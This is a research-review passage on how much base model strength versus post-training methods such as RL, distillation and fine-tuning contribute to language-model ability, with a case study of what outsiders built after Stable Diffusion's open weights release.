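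Some methods help little until the base model is strong enough. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, and small models gained little from seeing solved examples in the prompt. An actor whose model is below such a threshold needs a stronger base model to benefit much, however good the method is.

Above the threshold, the gain may keep growing with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They conclude that progress in algorithms has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small developers. If an enhancement behaved the same way, with a gain of 10 for the company above and 20 for its rival, sharing it would widen the rival's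 lead from 400 to 800 times. But the evidence is thin. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The experiments also concern pretraining, not enhancements.

FLOP are also a rough guide to the strength of a base model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many, yet R1 did about as well on many mathematics and reasoning tests. Both companies used reasoning training, so if the guess is right, DeepSeek made up for the tenfold difference in compute with better data and methods elsewhere in training, at least on those tests.

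In a follow-up for SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to project how much enhancements add over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient, partly because a gain on the "average task" is ill-defined, and called for experiments on how enhancements combine. The compute-equivalent gain gives a rough idea of how much an enhancement adds, but for a particular actor and task it is better to run the comparison directly.

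### The same recipe on different base models

An early comparison of this kind was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). In spring 2023, developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some, such as the makers of Vicuna, reported that their models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. To test that claim, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

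About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on benchmarks of knowledge, factual questions and programming. This is clearest in the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

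| Model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the unmodified LLaMA. Raters without specialist knowledge mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones. More imitation data barely improved benchmark scores, whereas larger base models improved them steadily, so Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models.

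That conclusion was too broad. Even in the study's own data, 6,000 narrowly chosen examples raised the larger LLaMA's score from 20 to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's 31. Orca, released soon afterwards, was trained on long explanations instead of ordinary chat and roughly matched ChatGPT on a wide range of tests. The study does establish that a modest amount of ordinary chat adds little knowledge, and that human preference is a poor measure of ability.

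In January 2025, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with better material by distilling R1. It fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on solutions in which R1 had written out its reasoning. Epoch AI collects the models' percentage scores on the AIME mathematics competition, a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
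|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with R1's solutions | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5 with R1's solutions | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 with R1's solutions | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 with R1's solutions | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 itself | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

With the same teacher and the same method, the largest Qwen model scored two and a half times as high on AIME as the smallest. Most of the gain comes below 14 billion weights. From 14 to 32 billion, the AIME score rises by 2.9 points, less than one problem. On MATH, size hardly matters above 7 billion weights. An actor who needs help with ordinary competition problems would therefore gain little from a larger base model, while one who needs help with graduate-level science would still gain from each increase in size.

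Two base models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical RL to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion weights. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

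Qwen improved more because, even before training, it checked its intermediate results and abandoned approaches that were failing. Llama rarely did either, and RL can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts. Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a few worked puzzles that contained such behaviour, and under the same RL it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed checking and backtracking. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30 to 35%.

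Because those examples came from the puzzle itself, Gandhi and colleagues also tried general mathematical text. They trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of it, rewritten to keep the original documents' checking and backtracking. RL again brought Llama level with Qwen. At the price Huynh gives for training Qwen3 8B, one pass over that much text would cost less than $4.

So here a better base model and a better recipe were substitutes. Either one added about 30 points to Llama's result, so an actor who had only Llama needed the recipe rather than a stronger model. But the recipe also relied on strong models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the worked puzzles, and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model rewrote the mathematical text. The study also covers only one game and two small models, so it can't show that a few million tokens would close the gap on harder work.

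Other teams have found the same difference between the two families. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), RL applied directly to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did significantly worse than plain supervised fine-tuning, so the researchers fine-tuned both models first. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) reports negligible gains when a recipe designed for Qwen was used on Llama 3.1 8B. The recipe started to work after the researchers switched to the instruction-tuned Llama and ordered the problems from medium to hard. Comparing two base models with a fixed recipe can therefore be unfair, because the recipe may favour the model it was tuned for. Researchers should tune the recipe a little for each base model, with the same tuning budget, before comparing scores.

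### The same base model with different recipes

The reverse test keeps the base model fixed and changes the training that follows. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two recipes for the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only RL, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. This raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with voting among several answers. For R1, DeepSeek added worked examples, further fine-tuning and a second round of RL. R1 scored 79.8%, only about two points more than R1-Zero without voting, but it no longer mixed English and Chinese and was better at writing and general questions.

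So a recipe can add more than 60 points on a strong base model, but the same recipe does less on a small one. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that small models did better when DeepSeek fine-tuned them on R1's solutions than when it trained them with the same RL. The better recipe for a small model therefore needed a strong model as a teacher.

Differences between good recipes are usually smaller than the difference between a good recipe and none. *RLP* (2025) tests a method that brings RL into pretraining, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The base model averaged 34.5% on science benchmarks. After the new method and ordinary post-training, it averaged 64.5%, compared with 58.9% when ordinary continued pretraining replaced the new method. The new method therefore accounts for only 5.6 points of the 30-point gain over the base model.

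It is best to run both tests together. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested all eight combinations of two starting models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two training algorithms. The starting model had a more lasting effect than the feedback or the algorithm. The study measured how models balance honesty against kindness, not ability, but the same design can be used to test ability. With two base models and two recipes, an actor needs only four runs to see whether the gains add up, overlap or reinforce each other.

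### Three errors in dividing the credit

Even a well-designed comparison misleads if the test problems were in the base model's training data. Suppose 6 of 30 competition problems appeared there with solutions, but the raw base model rambles and never states an answer. Fine-tuning that only teaches it to finish its answers could raise the score by 20 percentage points, which would look like better reasoning. The R1 distillations carry this risk, since the AIME 2024 problems were online months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Gudibande and colleagues raise the same worry about ChatGPT, whose training data they could not inspect. Testing on problems written after the base model's training cutoff, or on private problems from the actor's own work, avoids this.

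A narrow benchmark can make a small model look almost equal to a large one. The smallest R1 distillation is 13 points behind R1 on MATH, but on GPQA Diamond it scores 33.8%, when guessing among four options would give 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. Developers also tune small models to popular benchmarks, and OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. An actor should test the model on several kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for.

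The easiest mistake is to credit the last step with the whole result. R1-Zero's score rose 62 points during RL, but the same RL would have raised a weak base model's score much less. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that making a base model begin its answer with certain words, without any training, achieves a large part of the gain from RL and in several cases matches it. None of the openings tested worked for Llama 3.1 8B, on which RL recipes for Qwen also failed. The finding applies to RL run directly on a base model. Researchers still disagree about whether longer post-training adds new ability.

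Cues probably work because pretraining data now contain many worked solutions that open in similar ways. Developers of the open models Olmo and SmolLM3 put synthetic reasoning into the training mix, so these base models have already had some of the training that used to come later. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, which it had built on the older V2.5. Subtracting V3's score from R1's would therefore understate what reasoning training contributed. Anyone who downloads a base model trained this way also gets some of the developer's know-how.

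## Find out whether post-training adds ability or draws it out

If post-training only makes a model do reliably what it could already do sometimes, no post-training recipe can replace a strong base model. If it can also teach abilities the base model lacks, an actor with a weak model and good know-how has a way to catch up. Researchers have argued about this since 2023, and the answer now seems to depend on how close the base model is to solving the task.

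Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it the style and format for answering users. To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 examples, three quarters of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Raters compared answers to 300 prompts, and in 43% of cases they judged the fine-tuned model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

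LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs little data to become a pleasant chatbot. It is weaker evidence about ability, because it relies on raters' preferences, which also made Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models look better than they were. It also came out before developers used RL to train models for long reasoning, so it can't explain R1-Zero's large gain in competition mathematics.

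### What pass@k can separate

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is independently right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 5%, its pass@10 is about 40% and its pass@100 is over 99%. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 therefore means that the model can solve the problem but usually fails on a single attempt.

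In the invented example below, the base model sometimes solves problem A, rarely solves problem B and never solves problem C. Each problem's column shows the percentage chance that a single answer is right.

| Model | A | B | C | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 67 |
| RL draws out ability | 90 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 67 |
| RL draws out ability but narrows it | 99 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
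| RL adds ability | 90 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 100 |

Pass@1 rises in all three cases after RL and hardly separates them. Pass@256 rises only if the model has learned to solve C.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why RL tends to draw ability out. Many RL methods reward good answers but penalise the model for drifting away from the base model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training gives an answer y the probability

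q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where p₀ is the base model's probability, R is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A base model that is right once in 1,000 attempts becomes right 96% of the time. One that is right once in a trillion attempts is still right only about twice in 100 million. Some recipes drop the penalty, which gives training more freedom, but RL still learns only from answers that the model happens to produce.

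### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The starting models were base models in mathematics, but those for programming and visual reasoning had already had instruction training. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, as in the third row of the table.

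A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a wrong program almost never passes all the tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms and found little difference between them. With each, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So knowing which published algorithm to pick seems to help little, although a much better algorithm could still draw out a lot more of the base model's ability. They leave open whether a model trained for far longer would eventually overtake the base model.

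In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 school-level word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong on its default answer but right after RL. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

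The base model could already solve all 29 problems. But it solved them in almost a quarter of its attempts on average, so these were easy problems that it only narrowly missed, and the result gives little evidence about hard ones.

Du and colleagues also examined the internals of a similar model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A short RL run mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and the markers around the final answer. When they strengthened the same features by hand in the model without RL, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after RL (17.5%). Much of the apparent early gain in reasoning therefore came from presenting answers in a format the grading program could detect.

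Drawing out ability can still be very valuable. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts is useless to someone who can't tell which answer is right, and RL can make the model dependable. But the actor must start with a base model that sometimes succeeds.

### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so any gain from training on them must come from what the model already has. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which fits the difference between Qwen and Llama that Gandhi and colleagues found on Countdown.

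Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the model. In their account, clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to reason by writing program code, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. On freshly generated calculations, only correct rewards improved Qwen steadily.

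Memorised problems cannot explain all the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found gains on newly generated problems. The experiments used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. Even correct rewards did little on early checkpoints. Later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones mostly didn't. Random rewards began to produce large gains in some runs once the model had entered mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected, task-focused data.

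In one experiment, two neighbouring checkpoints learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint wrote the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80%. So the state of the model affects how much it gains from training, apart from the quality of the answers it samples.

These results support the view that post-training draws out existing ability in models trained on a lot of mathematics, but they vary widely between runs and the average gains are modest.

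### Evidence that RL can add ability

The RL runs in these studies may have been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue this in *ProRL* and report that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* adds that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and that the model sometimes got worse. NVIDIA's next method therefore samples more answers per problem, but the company measured its speed on 64 H100 data-centre chips, which have far more computing power than a hobbyist's single graphics card. Du and colleagues also saw a modest real gain from longer training, with the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps. At a much larger scale, Cursor saw best-of-k scores rise along with average scores when it trained its coding model Composer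 2.

The order of training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion weights and applied RL to its checkpoints. Applying RL directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level mathematics. When they first fine-tuned the checkpoint on worked solutions, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. This suggests that some of the narrowing comes from the fine-tuning that usually precedes RL. But they tested only up to 32 attempts, and Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with the RL-trained models.

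Other researchers have tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has practised only separately, with mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models mastered single mathematical skills through RL but nearly always failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL helped a model progress from chains of two sub-problems to chains of three to five, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without them, RL did not help, even though the model had each individual skill.

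RL works better when the training problems require combining skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL on Countdown carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with a structure absent from training. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model solved 69.4% of three-part problems after RL on two-part problems, versus 40.3% after ordinary RL. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks. An actor who wants an agent for multi-step office work should therefore spend on complete, checkable tasks before exercises in single skills.

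### Gains at the edge of competence

In nearly all these experiments, nobody knows exactly what was in the base model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million weights, on artificial word problems. Each problem requires a known number of arithmetic operations, and an answer counts as correct only if every step is right. The pretraining problems required 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then ran RL on problems with different numbers of operations and measured pass@128.

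On problems of up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems of more than 10 operations. It helped even on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. RL on problems of 17 to 20 operations did not produce such gains, because the model had too few successes to learn from.

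They also varied how much of the pretraining data used a second story setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that setting made up 0.1% or less of the data, RL could not transfer the skill to it. When it made up 1%, with only the simplest problems included, RL transferred the skill well.

So RL added ability only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems lay just beyond what the model could do reliably. The study used tiny models in an artificial world, so the 1% threshold probably won't hold elsewhere. But it explains why competent researchers got opposite results. RL drew out existing ability when they tested familiar mathematics, and added some when they built unfamiliar tasks of the right difficulty.

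### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how bad things can get when the base model has no foothold at all. Their theorem assumes that

- training changes only the model's last layer,
- each question has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of N tokens with V options for each,
- some setting of the last layer picks the correct token at every position by at least a margin γ, and
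- the reward is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability α. RL can then raise this to 1 − ε with roughly

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, meaning checks of a sampled answer. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 1/α is 1,000, which is affordable. If it can only guess, 1/α is Vᴺ. In one of their experiments V was 32 and N was 128, so Vᴺ is more than 10¹⁹². Four of the 32 question types in that experiment started with a chance of success below one in a trillion, and after 4,000 training steps their chance was still about zero.

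For a set of questions, the number of queries needed depends on the hardest question that the actor wants to solve. An actor who accepts a 10% failure rate can leave out the tenth of the questions on which the base model is least likely to succeed. The number of queries then depends on the hardest question left. If the base model can only guess at that question, the number may grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from rewards for complete answers can avoid this.

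Rewarding each step avoids this problem. A lock with four dials of ten digits takes up to 10,000 attempts if it opens only when all four are right. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 attempts are enough. In the same way, a checker that confirms each token reduces the relevant number from Vᴺ to about N × V, or 4,096 in the experiment. But the actor needs a checker that can judge every step, which is realistic for some calculations but much harder for a legal brief.

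The theorem describes a worst case. In practice, RL can change all layers, most questions have many acceptable answers, and training on easier problems can make a model able to solve harder ones, as Zhang and colleagues found. Still, the theorem gives a precise reason to doubt that more RL alone can fix a model that never succeeds.

### Whole solutions and component skills

A model that never solves a task may lack the necessary skills, or it may have them but fail to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measures. Full-solution support is how often the base model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. Coverage of component skills is how reliably the model carries out its weakest step when told which step to do. If it gets a task's three steps right 95%, 90% and 20% of the time, its coverage is 20%.

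If both are high, RL should make the model more reliable. If the model has the components but never produces a full solution, it needs help combining them. If it lacks the components, it has to learn them first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different lessons and then applied the same RL to all of them. The results for two of them are in per cent.

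| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 before RL | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 after RL | Gemma-3-1B, pass@64 before RL | Gemma-3-1B, pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One operation, 300 combined examples | 3.3 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 23.4 |
| Both operations separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.6 |
| Both separately, 100 combined examples | 18.0 | 45.2 | 63.3 | 97.9 |
| Both separately, 300 combined examples | 89.3 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.9 |

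Qwen could do both operations perfectly, but it learned nothing from RL until it had seen examples that combined them. One hundred such examples were enough for RL to start working. In this case, a little know-how and data solved a problem that no amount of extra RL seemed likely to solve, without a stronger base model.

Full-solution support predicted the outcome better than component coverage did. The models in the second row improved even though they still failed at the second operation when asked to do it alone. Qu concedes that coverage has not yet been shown to be useful as a separate predictor. Coverage is still useful for choosing a remedy.

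### Measure pass@k before paying for RL

Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it. Pass@k before RL predicts the final score better than it predicts the size of the gain. A model with 4 billion weights started higher than one with 1 billion but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain from RL much more than the larger size did.

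Current accuracy alone poorly predicts how much a model will gain from RL. Mao and colleagues applied the same RL, with correct rewards, to two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on artificial arithmetic. The best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other. Measuring pass@k with many attempts might have revealed the difference beforehand, but a short trial run of RL is a safer test.

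For an actor with a task in mind, the test could go like this:

1. Collect about 200 problems from the real task that the base model cannot have seen, with a program that checks the answers.
2. Sample 64 answers to each, with the settings planned for RL. Raw base models often need solved examples in the prompt, and Bansal and colleagues used eight.
3. For each problem, count the correct answers c among the n = 64 and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
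4. Read some of the correct answers to the hardest problems, to rule out lucky guesses.
5. Leave out problems that the model nearly always solves, and train on similar problems to those it solves sometimes. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating this sorting as the model improves.
6. Do a short RL run and check pass@1 and pass@64 on problems kept out of training.

At 2,000 tokens per answer, step 2 produces about 26 million tokens. For scale, training Qwen3 8B on that many tokens would cost about $11 at the price Huynh gives. If pass@64 is high and pass@1 is low, the actor already has a good enough base model but lacks a way to make it reliable. If the actor has a checker and only a few problems to solve, sampling many answers may be cheaper than RL.

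Even if all 64 answers to a problem are wrong, the true chance of success could be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Gemma solved none of Qu's 150 test problems before RL, but it solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, which was apparently enough for RL to work. The actor should therefore sample the training problems too. If successes are very rare, RL will be slow at best, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all fail. With eight answers per group and a success rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 125 contains a success.

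If the success rate stays at zero, the next step is to find out where the model gets stuck, by testing the component skills separately or supplying the first few steps of a solution. A model that has the component skills may need only a few hundred worked examples of how to combine them, a series of gradually harder problems, or rewards for each step. A model that lacks them needs further training on suitable text or on solutions from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RL, raised a model above its base at every k they tested. If the model still never succeeds after this training, the actor needs a stronger base model more than RL expertise.

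## Look at what an open release changed: Stable Diffusion

Starting in August 2022, anyone with a gaming computer could download and run Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its best-known rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's servers. Comparing the two gives a rough before-and-after test of what outsiders do once they have a strong model's weights.

### What went online, and who paid for it

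Björn Ommer, Robin Rombach and colleagues at universities in Heidelberg and Munich designed Stable Diffusion with Patrick Esser of the company Runway. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a British copyright judgment, the university group published its code and a first set of weights in December 2021 and an improved model in April 2022. Stability AI, a London start-up, then gave the researchers access to a large cluster of Amazon's computers. Ommer credited this computing power and additional training examples with making the model one of the strongest of its kind. Those stronger weights became public eight months after the code.

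CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* lists 150,000 chip-hours of training on 256 A100 data-centre chips, which comes to about 24 days. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave the market price as $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, quotes him as putting it at about $300,000. These figures work out to $4 and $2 per chip-hour, and neither seems to include salaries or data collection.

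Stable Diffusion is light to run because it works on compressed pictures. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains that fits the description. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels is 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version with 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer, and a second network then expands the result to full size. The model also has only about a billion weights. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

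The licence allowed commercial use and modification. Stability AI told the US Congress in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023) that the licence prohibited unlawful, exploitative or misleading use. Anyone who shares a fine-tuned version must pass these restrictions on, according to SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*. The download also included an adjustable filter for unwanted pictures.

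### DALL-E 2 as the comparison

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in stages, starting with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in March 2022 and letting anyone sign up from September. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) set the price at $15 for about 460 pictures beyond a free monthly allowance. The company monitored use and blocked violent, adult and political content and attempts to depict public figures. Developers could not build on the model through an API until November.

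DALL-E 2 reached a mass audience despite these limits. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports more than 1.5 million users in September, making over 2 million pictures a day. Stability's own website for Stable Diffusion also had about 1.5 million users by mid-October, and people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times. The Decoder judged DALL-E 2 the better model at the time.

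DALL-E 2's users could edit pictures or ask for variations, but they couldn't train the model because OpenAI offered no fine-tuning. Access to the weights wasn't the only difference between the two models, since Stable Diffusion was also free to run and could depict people whom OpenAI blocked. Price and filters may explain much of Stable Diffusion's popularity, but not the tens of thousands of modified versions that followed, because each of those required access to the weights.

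### Four ways to modify the model

In training, an image model receives a picture with known noise added and has to predict that noise. The loss is the average squared error

L = E‖ε − ε̂(z, t, y)‖²

where ε is the added noise, ε̂ the model's prediction, z the noisy compressed picture, t the amount of noise and y the description. The four main community methods all reduce this loss on new pictures. They differ in which numbers they change.

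| Method | What it trains | Pictures | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One new "word" | 3 to 5 | Two V100 data-centre chips, 5,000 steps |
| DreamBooth | The whole image network | 3 to 5 | One A100, about 5 minutes |
| LoRA | A small add-on | A few | As little as 8 minutes |
| ControlNet | A copy of part of the network | 200,000 in one test | One 24-gigabyte gaming card, 5 days |

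Textual inversion adds a word for a particular object, such as a teapot, without changing the model itself. The part of the model that processes text turns each word into a list of numbers. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) searched for a new list that makes the model reproduce the object, and assigned it to an invented word that the user can put into any description. When Gal and colleagues gave DALL-E 2 a picture of the same object and asked for variations, the results tended to lose the object's distinctive details.

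*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes the weights themselves. It pairs a few photographs of one dog with the description "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters. Training on so few pictures can make the model lose its ability to generate other dogs. To prevent this, DreamBooth has the model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs before training, then adds the loss on those pictures to the loss on the photographs.

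LoRA produces files small enough to share easily. According to Replicate's *Introducing LoRA*, DreamBooth took around twenty minutes and produced a file of several gigabytes, while a LoRA add-on was about 5 megabytes. Training an add-on for FLUX, a newer and larger model, takes about 20 pictures, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

ControlNet lets the user dictate the layout of a picture with a sketch, a pose or a depth map, which records how far away each point is. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, froze the model, copied the half that analyses the picture, and trained the copy to read the sketch. For one block F with weights Θ and input x, the new output is

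y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′))

where c is the sketch, Θ′ the copied weights, and Z₁ and Z₂ are connecting layers that start at zero. At first, therefore, y = F(x; Θ), and the untrained copy cannot damage the picture.

The ControlNet paper compared a ControlNet for depth maps, trained on one gaming card, with Stability's own depth model, trained on a cluster for thousands of GPU-hours with more than 12 million pictures. Twelve people practised telling the two models' pictures apart, then identified them correctly 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the ControlNet was built on Stable Diffusion 2, so it matched Stability's depth enhancement using a base model that was already available for free.

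### How much the base model contributed

Ruiz and colleagues' data can separate the effect of know-how from that of the model, because they include different methods on the same model and the same method on different models. The researchers measured how closely generated pictures resembled the real subject. Other real photographs of the subject score 0.774 on this measure.

| Base model | Method | Resemblance |
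|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Textual inversion | 0.569 |
| Stable Diffusion | DreamBooth | 0.668 |
| Imagen (Google, closed) | DreamBooth | 0.696 |

The better method added 0.099 and the better model 0.028, so for someone who already had Stable Diffusion, know-how limited results on this task more than the model did. The test covers 30 subjects and two strong base models, so it can't show what DreamBooth would do for a weak one.

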